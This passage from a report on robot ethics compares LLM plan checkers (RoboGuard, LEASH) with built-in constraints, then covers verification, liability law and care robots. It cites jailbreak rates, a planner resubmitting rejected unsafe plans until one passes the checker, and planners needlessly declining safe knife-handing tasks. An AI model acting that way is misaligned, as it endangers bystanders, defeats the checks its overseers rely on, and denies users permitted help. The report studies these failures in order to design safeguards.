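where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". If the planner proposes to drive to the corridor, then the lobby, then the exit, ordinary software follows the plan one action at a time and finds that the third action breaks φ₁. The robot doesn't carry out the plan, and RoboGuard substitutes one that satisfies the formula. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last stage never passes a plan that violates φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes.

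They tested RoboGuard with a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and three rules, which were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The seven harmful orders included blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone, and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. With ten wordings of each order and three kinds of surroundings, this made 210 trials for each way of giving the orders. In simulation, the results were:

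| Orders to the robot | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders in plain words: unsafe plans | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful orders designed to defeat the planner's refusals: unsafe plans | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, by someone who can see RoboGuard's workings: unsafe plans | Not applicable | 5.2% |
| Safe tasks: completed | 100% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the planner refused nearly every harmful order given in plain words but accepted nearly all of them from someone determined to get past its refusals, so a refusal is weak evidence that the planner is safe. In a smaller test of 35 orders on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every unsafe plan.

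RoboGuard's proof covers only the step from formula to plan. A second language model still writes the formula, and the failures occurred there, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Without step-by-step reasoning by this model, the rate of unsafe plans in one set of trials rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map. In one trial, the order was to find a person and collide with him. RoboGuard let the robot start exploring because the map was still empty, and wrote a constraint once the robot had detected someone. If the robot's sensors had missed him, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to enforce. Arkin's governor also depends on perception, but people wrote its prohibitions in advance.

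Zhu and colleagues take a less formal approach in LEASH, the safeguard they tested on the 2026 models. The planner reads a written safety policy, and a second, faster model applies the same policy at three points. It scores the order before planning begins, each action before it runs, and some irreversible steps, such as opening the gripper or pouring, just before they happen. If the score is too low, the software blocks the step. Because the second model uses the camera images, it can detect that the robot is moving a cup of water over a laptop, which no distance limit would do.

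| Planner | Harmful runs, simulated arm | With LEASH | Harmful runs, real arm | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 1% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 6% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 13% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

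The zero harm counts for the real arm are encouraging but come from few runs. A robot that caused harm in one run out of five would still cause none in 13 runs about 5% of the time. The researchers also added the written policy and the outside checks at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the totals which did more. Judging by the logs, both seem to have helped. In simulation, the first check blocked about half of the harmful orders, and the two stronger GPT-6 planners, which were given the policy, refused the rest.

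Some of the remaining harm came from poor control of the arm rather than poor judgement. Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and its own camera this way. Neither a constitution nor a plan checker would prevent such collisions, so the robot also needs limits on speed and force.

Any check that sends a rejected action back to the planner has a further weakness, because the planner can try again. Suppose a checker wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals. If the planner submits ten different unsafe versions of a plan, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This can happen without malicious intent if the planner keeps searching for a way to finish the task.

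Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model in this situation to fail the task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The rule is good, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a model that endorses the rule may still break it. A robot's designer can enforce a similar rule from outside the model by having the software stop the robot and call a person after the third rejection. With the same invented error rate, this cuts the chance of an unsafe plan getting through to about 14%.

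### A short list of permitted skills

The strictest design gives the planner very little to choose from. In a method called SayCan, engineers write a fixed list of skills, and the robot picks the one with the highest value of

p(skill helps with the order) × p(robot can do it now)

The language model supplies the first probability. It can't select a violent skill if the list contains none, whatever it would output about violence. The robot is therefore an implicit ethical agent again, at least for the skills the list leaves out.

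The list has to allow few enough commands for a person to review them all. A patrol robot that can drive to any of 12 waypoints, stop, record, play one of six messages or call an officer has 21 possible commands, and a buyer can go through them in an afternoon. A single function such as "pick up one object and put it on or in another" allows 870 combinations in a room with 30 objects, and one of them may be putting the phone in the bowl of water. The developers who declare functions for a planner such as ER 2 therefore make a safety decision each time they choose how general a function should be.

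Even a very short list of options doesn't control which option the robot chooses for which person. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested this using SayCan's method of choosing between options. The researchers wrote 16 prompts for robot tasks, each with a fixed set of answers. A security patrol robot had to rate a person's risk as low, medium or high, and a rescue robot had to rate people's priority on the same scale. Other robots had to decide how far to stand from someone, how much to trust a co-worker, or which of two people to ask to do the laundry. The researchers changed only the description of the person, by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age, and compared the probabilities that the models gave to each answer.

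Several highly rated models of the time gave directly discriminatory answers, labelling "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. In a separate test without fixed answers, the researchers gave the models dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions, and every model failed. The accepted instructions included taking away people's mobility aids.

A list of permitted skills would have prevented the theft of a wheelchair but not the discriminatory risk ratings, because low, medium and high are all permitted answers. The patrol robot with 21 commands could discriminate just as easily by calling an officer more often about Romani visitors than about others. These models are now old, but the tests by Zhu and colleagues didn't cover discrimination, so the better results of 2026 are no evidence that the problem has gone.

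Azeem and colleagues call the security task "inherently problematic", since a person's identity doesn't cause a security risk. For police robots, part of the remedy is to leave risk ratings out of the software and personal descriptions out of the planner's prompt. Withholding personal details is harder when the planner takes video as input, because the video shows the people anyway. The robot could call an officer when a simple sensor detects an event, such as a forced door, rather than relying on the planner's impression of whoever is standing beside the door.

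### When better moral reasoning makes constraints less necessary

Better models cause less harm. Without any outside check, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11% of simulated runs, and the weaker GPT-6 Luna in 61%. Nobody could write a rule for every household accident, so for jobs like clearing a table, a planner that accounts for the allergy and the power strip is more useful than a longer list of prohibitions. As planners improve, designers can reasonably drop many of the detailed rules about phones and milk. This makes most sense where mistakes do little damage and can be undone, and where the person giving the order is the one a mistake would hurt.

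Police robots rarely meet those conditions. If they ever applied force, an error rate that is tolerable when a mistake means spilled milk would be far too high. A fleet that carried out 200 orders a day and caused serious harm in one of every 1,000 would hurt someone about every five days. The orders would also usually come from an officer rather than from the person at risk.

A planner with excellent judgement can also act on false information. Suppose a man tells a robot that he is locked out of his flat, but the flat belongs to a woman who is hiding from him. The planner might have the robot open the door to help him. Better moral reasoning might lead the planner to ask for proof, but wouldn't enable it to tell whether the proof was genuine. If the robot can't open doors without an officer's approval, the officer has a chance to check who lives there.

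More caution in the planner also has a drawback. Zhu and colleagues asked the real arm to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand someone a small knife. None of the four stronger models completed either task safely, and in many runs the robot never began. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two of these models that the researchers tested most fully, had rarely declined such tasks. A planner that hesitates whenever people are near would be little use to police, who send robots to places because people are there. If limits on speed and force already make contact harmless, designers may be able to let the planner hesitate less.

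Designers may benefit more from using a strong moral reasoner to check plans than to make them. RoboGuard's results suggest this, since its second model wrote much better constraints when it reasoned step by step, and nobody giving the robot orders could argue with it. Absolute bans, such as the ban on weapons, don't need a moral reasoner for either task, because the designer can leave the function out.

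A checker adds most when it makes different mistakes from the planner. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares Google DeepMind's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering the holes in the one before. But Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the constraints. If that model doesn't recognise a hammer as a weapon when planning, it may well not recognise it when writing the constraints, and vice versa. A police force that buys a robot with a plan checker should ask whether the planner's and checker's models come from the same developer, and whether anyone has looked for dangers that both miss.

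## Testing the constraints and assigning liability when they fail

A maker that says its patrol robot can't strike anyone is making a promise that testers can challenge and a court may one day have to enforce, but someone must first state exactly what the promise covers. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, who classify a vehicle with Arkin's governor as an implicit ethical agent, offer definitions that help with this.

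### The definitions, worked on a patrol robot

They describe a robot in a single situation by four sets of actions:

- A: everything the robot could do
- Gα: what the robot treats as permitted
- Gβ: what ethics permits, meaning the standard people hold the robot to rather than a particular philosophical theory
- C: what counts as a defect, because the maker promised that the robot wouldn't do it

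Ethics has to treat equivalent actions alike, and it never permits a defect. In symbols, C ∩ Gβ = ∅, which means that the two sets have no member in common. The robot is then an implicit ethical agent in that situation if it meets three conditions:

1. The actions it permits are all ethically equivalent.
2. The actions it doesn't permit are exactly the defects: A \ Gα = C.
3. It permits only what ethics permits: Gα ⊆ Gβ.

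Suppose a patrol robot in a parking garage comes across a man trying car doors. It can wait, report him to an officer, block his path or strike him. Suppose waiting and reporting are equally acceptable and the other two are wrong. If the robot permits only waiting and reporting, and its maker has promised that it will never block or strike anyone, it meets all three conditions.

An explicit ethical agent must sort its options in line with their ethical status, and at least one of its wrong actions must not be a defect, that is, (A \ Gβ) \ C ≠ ∅. A second robot, which decides for itself when to block someone's path, meets both conditions. If it blocks the man, it acts wrongly but doesn't malfunction, because its maker never promised that it wouldn't block him. Striking him would still be a defect. So a robot that combines judgement with constraints counts as explicit, but its maker is still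 bound by its promises.

The definition of an implicit agent has a consequence that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues don't draw. Take any action that ethics permits. It can't be a defect, and by condition 2 everything the robot rules out is a defect, so the robot must permit this action too. Condition 3 says that the robot permits nothing else. The two sets are therefore identical:

Gα = Gβ

A robot fails the definition if its constraints forbid anything that ethics permits, even though cautious designers build such robots. If the man gives up on the cars and walks towards an icy ramp with a warning sign, ethics might now permit the robot to block him without requiring it to. A robot that never blocks anyone would then no longer meet the definition.

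| Robot | It permits | Ethics permits | Defects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never blocks or strikes; man trying car doors | wait, report | wait, report | block, strike | Implicit |
| Judges when to block; man trying car doors | wait, report, block | wait, report | strike | Explicit |
| Never blocks or strikes; man near icy ramp | wait, report | wait, report, block | strike | Neither |

Adding "block" to the defects in the last row doesn't help, because ethics would then permit a defect.

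The paper's remark that a manufacturer's promise creates a moral obligation suggests a solution. Let G be what ethics would permit a machine in this position to do if nobody had promised anything, and let P be what the maker has promised the robot will never do. If we read Gβ as G \ P, the promise not to block people removes blocking from the permitted set, and the robot near the ramp qualifies again. On this reading, a cautious robot is an implicit ethical agent only if its maker has promised the caution. Without that promise, a court has nothing to hold the maker to, even if the robot never blocks anyone.

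But a promise can't remove an ethical requirement. If the man collapses, the robot has to report it. If its maker had promised for privacy's sake that it would never report anyone, the robot would have no acceptable action, as in Scheutz's case of the empty set.

Condition 1 also rules out a robot that may either wait or report when the man seems unwell, because reporting is better, even if both are acceptable. The designer can meet the condition by making the robot always report a person who seems unwell, and by promising that it will.

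### What engineers can prove

Engineers can sometimes prove that a robot will never take a forbidden action. They use formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a system meets a written requirement. In the most common method, model checking, software tests whether a rule φ holds in every possible run of a model M of the system. If it does, engineers write M ⊨ φ.

A robot's controller might have three yes-or-no inputs: whether a person is within a metre, whether the brakes are working and whether the robot is moving. These inputs have eight possible combinations, and a checker can confirm that the controller orders a stop in all four where a person is within a metre. Forty such inputs would have about a trillion combinations, so engineers prefer to verify a small separate component, such as a safety filter, rather than the whole robot.

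Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a check of this kind on a governor that used Asimov's laws to choose between two or three tasks. For each pair of tasks and each law, the model could rate either task as better or both as equal. Three tasks form three pairs, so three laws give nine comparisons and up to 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The checker confirmed that the governor broke a lower law only when every other task broke a higher one. Dennis and Fisher state that this proved only that the software followed the laws, not that anyone should want a robot to follow them.

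Their other example shows how much the answers to those two questions can differ. They programmed a smart home with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology under which a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one. Getting people safely out of a fire scored 10, and having the lights on scored −1 because it used electricity. Evacuation was worthwhile on balance, with a total of 9, but at night people could leave only if the lights were on, which made a bad consequence the means to a good one. The house therefore ruled out switching on the lights and evacuated no one.

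The software had applied the doctrine correctly. Dennis and Fisher doubt that asking people to approve the rules in advance would have caught the problem, since the rules looked reasonable. They recommend also checking specific scenarios where everyone knows the right answer, for example by testing whether the house evacuates in every fire, day or night. A police force could similarly ask for a check that the patrol robot always lets paramedics past, whatever else is going on.

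A proof also holds only under the model's assumptions. In July 2017, a K5 in Washington, D.C. left its patrol zone and drove into a fountain. Knightscope concluded that the robot's software had failed to detect a wheel skid on loose brick, which made its drop-detection system unsuitable there. A proof that the controller stops at every drop it detects would not have prevented the accident.

### What testers can only sample

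Nobody can prove how often a sensor will miss a child in a dark coat. Testers have to run trials, and even a perfect result proves less than people tend to assume. If the chance of a forbidden act in each encounter is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, the largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

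If a robot completes 3,000 trials without committing the forbidden act, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A patrol robot that has 100,000 encounters a year could therefore pass every trial and still commit the act 100 times a year. To lower the bound to one failure a year, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, those trials would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year of nonstop testing. If the robot fails just once in the original 3,000 trials, the bound rises to about 1 in 630.

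Even these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the robot will work in. Three thousand runs with the same few adults in an empty garage are weak evidence of how the robot will behave around toddlers. If only 30 of the trials used a toddler-sized dummy and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for toddlers would still be nearly 1 in 10. A software update can also make the old trials irrelevant, because the updated robot may behave differently.

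Testers can find faults faster by creating difficult conditions, such as crouching people, wet floors and blocked sensors. These trials don't measure how often the robot would fail in ordinary use, but the maker can learn what to fix from a single failure. If the robot has no arm, testers don't need to check whether it punches people and can concentrate on whether it drives into them.

### The patrol robot and the toddler

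On July 7, 2016, a K5 patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, collided with Harwin Cheng, a 16-month-old boy. The robot's maker and the boy's mother agreed that he fell and had a scrape and some swelling afterwards, but they gave very different accounts of how it happened.

According to Knightscope (2016), the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, and the robot stopped and he fell. Its sensors registered no vibration alert, and its motors did not show the fault that an obstacle would have caused. In *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016), his mother, Tiffany Teng, said that the robot hit his head and knocked him face down, and that it "did not stop and it kept moving forward". In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, she said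 that she saw it run over his right foot and tried to push it back.

Knightscope treated the missing alerts as evidence that its robot had not run over anyone. This inference depends on whether the sensors would detect a toddler's foot under a 300-pound machine, which someone could test by driving the same model over a dummy foot. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) interpreted the missing alerts as an admission that the sensors had failed to register an obstacle. Knightscope did not admit this in its report, but the alerts would be missing whether the robot avoided the child or ran over the foot without detecting it.

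Teng concluded that a robot meant to protect people had failed. Whether its behaviour broke a promise depends on how the promise was worded. If the promise was that the robot would never drive into anyone, its behaviour broke the promise on Teng's account but not on the company's. If the promise was that the robot would be stationary whenever anyone came within a metre, its behaviour broke the promise on both accounts, because even Knightscope says that it stopped only when the boy ran into it. A buyer should prefer the second wording, because it would have shown that the promise was broken without anyone having to decide whom to believe.

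Knightscope also pointed out that its K5s had run for more than 35,000 hours without a reported incident. By the same arithmetic as before, that record is compatible with a collision every 11,700 hours, or one every 16 months for a robot running day and night. The record also covers only incidents that people reported. A security guard had told the parents that a K5 hit another child that week, though nobody seems to have confirmed this.

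### Defects and bad decisions

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues write that a toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, however intelligent it is. They would treat a robot's breach of a built-in constraint the same way. Ordinary product liability applies, and the injured person doesn't have to ask what the robot was trying to do, because the maker promised that this wouldn't happen.

They think an explicit agent needs a different rule. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner that reasons about the consequences of its actions and usually keeps toddlers away from the stairs, but whose maker can't guarantee that it will never push one down. If it does, that alone doesn't prove a defect. They would ask whether the robot had a good excuse, much as a court asks whether a person took reasonable care. They therefore suggest a negligence standard for the machine's own decisions. The company that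 supplied the ethical reasoning might pay, or the robot itself might, as a legal stand-in for several companies that share the cost.

This follows from the definitions but would be hard on the person pushed down the stairs. Instead of showing that the robot pushed her, she would have to show that its decision was unreasonable, probably with the help of an expert she can't afford. It would also encourage makers to promise as little as possible, because an action that would be a clear breach if listed as a defect becomes an arguable mistake if left to the robot's judgement. The reason given for accepting this is a fear that strict liability, which makes the maker pay whether or not anyone was careless, would discourage work on explicit agents and leave nobody with a reason to find out what went wrong inside the robot.

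### Police immunity in the United States

In the United States, someone hurt by a police robot may be unable to sue the officer, because qualified immunity makes officials liable only if they violated a "clearly established" right. Courts often want an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who was sitting with his arms raised when police released a dog on him. An earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but the court decided this wasn't close enough.

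Robots will keep producing new facts. If an officer uses one to pen a man in a corner for an hour, there may be no earlier case about robots and corners. Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but someone who sues a city over a violation of constitutional rights generally has to show that its policy or custom caused the harm. Isaacs and colleagues expect injured people to sue the makers instead. They separate three kinds of harm:

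| What happened | Example | Who should be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The robot worked, but police used it for a wrongful purpose | An officer uses it to injure a suspect maliciously | Police; also the maker, if it should have foreseen the misuse and built in a lockout |
| The robot malfunctioned during a proper task | It hits a bystander on patrol | The maker, unless it can rebut a presumption of fault; also police, if they chose an unsuitable task or place |
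| The robot did its task in a harmful way that nobody predicted | It catches a robber but injures people in the crowd | Perhaps both |

Immunity does the most damage in the first row. If the robot did what its maker said it would and the officer is immune, the injured man may get nothing. He could argue that a robot without a lockout is defective, but a court might not agree, and legislators might give the makers immunity too. He would be in a better position if the company had promised in writing that the robot can't block people. If it then penned him in, he could sue the company for breaking that promise, because the company has no immunity.

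Calo makes a similar distinction in A&E's *Robot Cops Are Coming Soon. How Much Power Will They Have?* (2018). If a person operates the robot remotely, that person is clearly responsible for wrongful force, even if the robot recommended it. Without an operator, a civil claim would probably concern the product. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires intent. Calo imagines a hybrid car that learns to charge its battery by running its engine in the garage overnight and kills the family with carbon monoxide. The maker could plausibly say it never foresaw this, which would leave "victims without perpetrators".

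Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund for people who can't get compensation through the courts, modelled on the American scheme for vaccine injuries. Makers and police would pay into it, and immunity wouldn't apply because the claim would be against the fund. Regulators would base each product's charge on its safety features and past claims, so a maker would pay less if it built in better constraints. To address the worry that nobody would investigate, the fund could refuse to settle a claim until the maker had handed over the robot's records.

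### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products that go on the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the old law. Some summaries still give the date as December 9, which was corrected in May 2026.

The directive treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after sale. A published promise that a robot stops within a metre of people should therefore raise the standard its maker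 must meet.

Several other provisions would help someone in Teng's position. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the maker refuses, if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption. A contract with the shopping centre can't remove the maker's liability to her, and an operator's share of the fault doesn't reduce it. If a faulty software update caused the harm, the maker can't avoid liability by arguing that the robot was sound when it left the factory.

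The directive has no exemption for robots that reason about ethics. European law therefore contradicts the idea that product liability suits only implicit agents, at least where someone has been injured. The distinction will probably still affect what the injured person has to prove. If a robot strikes someone after its maker promised that it couldn't, that looks like an obvious malfunction. If it was supposed to use judgement and judged badly, lawyers will argue about how much judgement people were entitled to expect, which is close to arguing about negligence. The maker may also plead that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence. The defence is more likely to succeed for a planner that behaves unpredictably than for a brake that fails.

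The directive has a large gap for police work. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. A man whom a robot wrongly held in a stairwell for 20 minutes, frightened but unhurt, would have to rely on national laws about the police.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, sets out what manufacturers must do before they sell a machine. It comes close to requiring implicit agency for autonomous machines, because their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". It also puts design constraints ahead of use rules by requiring manufacturers to first try to design hazards out, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about the rest. The regulation forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including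 changes the machine makes as it learns.

A police buyer shouldn't assume that these rules cover its robot. The directive that the regulation replaces excluded machines specially designed and built for police. That exclusion may well apply to a bomb robot, but probably not to a patrol robot that the maker also sells to shopping centres.

The rules on AI in machines will take effect later. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moves the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission has to write the detailed rules, which must apply from August 2, 2028. They will cover only AI whose failure could endanger people, and only in types of machine that already need outside assessment or can avoid it only by following approved standards. The British government expects few current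 machines to qualify, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. A robot that relies on machine learning to detect people in its path may qualify.

### Event logs

After the fountain accident, Knightscope worked out the cause from a partly damaged "black box", video and several days of tests at the site. The log was useful because nobody disputed that the robot had fallen in. In the toddler's case, the company held the log, interpreted it and published the result, while the family had only what they had seen.

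A useful log records the robot's final movements and, for each command, the sensor readings, what the planner requested, what the safety filter allowed and which constraint caused any difference between the two. It should also record the software version, every override and the name of whoever made it. An investigator can then tell whether the sensor missed a child, the filter let a bad command through or the brakes were slow. Raw video and distance readings matter most, because a log that stores only "no obstacle" doesn't let an investigator check whether the sensor was right.

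Some robots will also be able to explain their actions in words. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues warn against relying on these explanations, because several ethical theories can recommend the same action, and a machine that is good at producing reasons may give one that had nothing to do with what it did. Investigators need to know what caused the robot's movement, so they still need the log even when the robot provides an explanation.

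The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines to be able to record their software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. Records of safety software versions and of interventions must be kept for five years. These records exist only to show national authorities that the machine complies. An injured person would have to ask a court for evidence under the liability directive, which gives her three years to sue from the time she knows of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and by then the decision data may be gone. The AI Act will separately require high-risk systems to log events that help to identify risks, according to Better Regulation. That duty begins on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the Council of the EU's timetable.

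The public has a competing interest in having footage deleted quickly, because a patrol robot's video also records everyone who walks past. A robot could overwrite ordinary footage after a few days but lock the minutes around any contact, emergency stop or complaint.

### The supervisor's duty

As driverless cars do more of the driving, lawyers tend to shift liability from the driver to the maker. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police operators should instead bear more liability as their robots do more alone. Software may steer better than people, but there is no evidence that it is better at telling whether someone is dangerous or lying, so liability should give police a reason not to hand over those judgements.

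This makes sense for decisions that a supervisor has time to make, but less so for collisions. If she needs three seconds to notice a problem and press a button, a robot at walking pace has travelled about four metres, and she may be watching several others. Blaming her for the impact would excuse the department for giving her an impossible job. She should be responsible for where she sends the robot, whether she withdraws it when the area gets crowded, and how quickly she answers its calls. The department should be responsible for how many robots it gives her. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of the nearly 400-pound patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, where police might be liable for a malfunction because they put it among narrow platforms and deep tracks.

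The K5 incident in Palo Alto also suggests a duty to inspect a robot after it touches someone. By Knightscope's account, the K5 resumed its patrol as soon as the boy's guardians had picked him up and the path was clear. A robot that has just touched a child may have a faulty sensor, so it should stay where it is until a person has inspected it, unless it is blocking someone's way out.

### What to demand in writing

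A police force has the most influence over a maker before it signs. Its contract should include:

1. **Measurable limits.** It should list the forbidden actions in terms that a log or tape measure can check, and state that any breach is a defect, whatever the robot's reasons.
2. **The evidence for each limit.** The maker should say whether it relies on hardware, a proof or trials. It should give the assumptions behind each proof and the number of trials for each kind of person, including children and wheelchair users.
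3. **A safe default for each place.** A garage, a stairwell and a hospital entrance may need different ones.
4. **The right to test.** The force should be able to run its own trials, repeat them after every update and refuse an update that loosens a limit.
5. **The log.** The contract should fix what the robot records and give an independent body a copy after any injury. Records of an injury should last until the time for suing has passed.
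6. **Supervision.** The maker should state how many robots one person can safely watch, and the force should agree not to exceed it.
7. **Payment.** The maker should carry insurance for injuries to the public, and no clause should make the city defend it against people its robot has hurt.

Makers will resist the first item most, sometimes with good reason, since no one can promise that a sensor will never miss a person. Makers can still promise a top speed, a stopping distance on a stated surface, and that the robot has no arm. If a maker won't promise anything about a particular action, the police force should assume the robot might do it and keep the robot away from anyone it could hurt.

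## Choosing between constraints and moral reasoning in care, emergency calls, schools, driving and war

A police force loses very little by leaving the weapon mount off a patrol robot. A nursing home can't rely on such bans as much, because a robot that may never touch anyone can't help a patient out of bed. The arguments about police robots suggest five questions for deciding how much judgement a robot needs in another setting. No single author proposes them as a set, and the answers don't add up to a score.

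1. **Can the designers list the forbidden acts in advance?** The list has to use terms the robot can check, such as speed, place or contact. "Never touch anyone" qualifies. "Never touch anyone who would mind" doesn't.
2. **Is there a safe default?** The robot needs something acceptable to do whenever it is unsure, in the place where it happens to be.
3. **Can the robot reach a person in time?** That person needs time to understand the situation as well as to answer.
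4. **How bad is wrongful inaction?** A robot that does nothing may leave someone waiting for an hour or leave them to die.
5. **Can the affected person contest the decision?** An objection is worth most before the harm happens, or while someone can still undo it.

If the designers can list the constraints the robot needs, and the robot has a safe default and a person to call, constraints are enough. If they can't, either a person or the robot has to judge each case, depending on how much time there is. If doing nothing could cause serious harm, that is a reason to give the robot more options. If the people affected can't object in time, that is a reason to take harmful options away. Both reasons apply in schools and in war.

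### Which harms a robot has to prevent

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, try to work out which harms a robot is responsible for preventing, since every robot fails to prevent many harms each day and most are not its responsibility. They start from the medical rule "do no harm", which treats causing harm as worse than allowing it. A surgeon who follows the rule may decline a risky operation that could save a patient's leg. Asimov's First Law blurs this difference because it forbids a robot both to injure anyone and to let anyone come to harm through inaction. Taken literally, the law would give a robot an endless duty to rescue people.

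The difference between causing and allowing harm also depends on the robot's job. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it has caused the infection that follows, although it only failed to remove something. Hutler and colleagues call the harms that a robot has to avoid or prevent its "sphere of responsibility", but they don't mean that anyone should blame the robot. In their example, an eldercare robot that can't climb stairs can't be responsible for preventing a fall on the upper floor, but it may be responsible for phoning for help if it can hear the fall.

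A designer could make that phone call a fixed rule by having a patrol robot call an ambulance whenever someone has lain still for 30 seconds. The robot can check this condition with its sensors, and a mistaken call does little damage. A duty to prevent harm therefore doesn't always require moral reasoning. The hard cases are those where the only useful action would also hurt someone or override their wishes, such as pushing a child out of a car's path.

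Before designers can write such rules, they have to know what counts as a harm. Hutler and colleagues want them to build a catalogue that links the features of objects to the vulnerabilities of people. A toy brick, for example, is harmless to an adult, but a toddler could choke on it. The catalogue would include damage to people's finances, feelings, dignity and reputation. A robot can distress someone without touching her, because elderly patients, for instance, can become as attached to a robot dog as to a real one.

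The catalogue of harms also has to fit the task. A surgical robot must treat an incision as acceptable and a nicked artery as a harm, though both are cuts. People are also entitled to take some risks with their own safety. Hutler and colleagues think a robot might have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object but might have no duty to stop a competent adult from doing something risky. By the same reasoning, a police drone that films a man repairing his own roof without a rope should leave him alone.

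The paper is theoretical and reports no results from a robot that used such a catalogue, although one member of the team was developing one. Its most practical advice is about who should write the catalogue. Nurses and surgical assistants should help design the robots that will work beside them, and elected institutions should settle trade-offs that affect everyone, such as the one between facial recognition and privacy.

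### Care: the medication reminder

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson built a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine, and ran it on a Nao robot. If a patient refuses, the system can accept the refusal, remind her again later, or tell an overseer, usually her doctor. It weighs its duties to prevent harm, do good, and respect her autonomy. The Andersons score each duty from −2 for a severe violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

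For each drug, the doctor supplies five facts: when the patient should take it, the most harm that missing it could do, how many hours that harm takes to develop, the most good it could do, and how many hours pass before that benefit is lost. The system uses these to update the scores as time passes. Suppose that missing a heart tablet does the maximum harm, 2, after eight hours. The harm score then changes at a rate of

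2 / 8 = 0.25 per hour

If the system tells the doctor once the harm reaches 1 (an invented threshold), it does so after four hours. If the doctor has entered a maximum harm of 0 for a vitamin pill, the system never has a harm-based reason to report a missed dose.

A timer could do the same job if someone worked out the four hours in advance and entered it beside the drug's name, without including the duties. For a single drug, then, the explicit ethical agent reduces to an implicit one with a single rule. The reasoning becomes more useful when tasks compete. The Andersons' later eldercare robot also has to keep its battery charged and check on patients who haven't moved for a long time, and a designer would need a much longer table to cover every combination.

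Adam Poulsen is the strongest advocate of moral reasoning in care. He argues that good care depends on decisions made with a particular patient at a particular moment, which no designer can make beforehand. A robot that can't work out that an old man needs company may keep him safe but leave him lonely. Poulsen also expects a worldwide shortage of carers to make such robots necessary. He answers van Wynsberghe and Robbins' comparison of robots to therapy dogs by arguing that a therapy dog would be better if it understood its patients' values.

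Neither side relies on a trial with patients. A useful trial would compare the Andersons' robot with a plain timer and count missed doses, needless calls to the doctor and complaints.

Hutler and colleagues support the Andersons' method of teaching robots from examples but worry about what the robots would learn. One principle the Andersons derived for human health workers is to challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would do any harm or prevent a great deal of good. A nurse can often tell whether a patient is refusing tablets because she is confused or because they make her sick. Hutler and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a robot to make that judgement.

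This worry is less serious for the reminder robot because it can't force a pill into a patient's mouth or hide one in her food. If it misjudges her, it nags her or phones her doctor. The phone call takes away some of her privacy, so a patient whose mind is clear should be able to turn off the calls.

### Emergency calls: Corti

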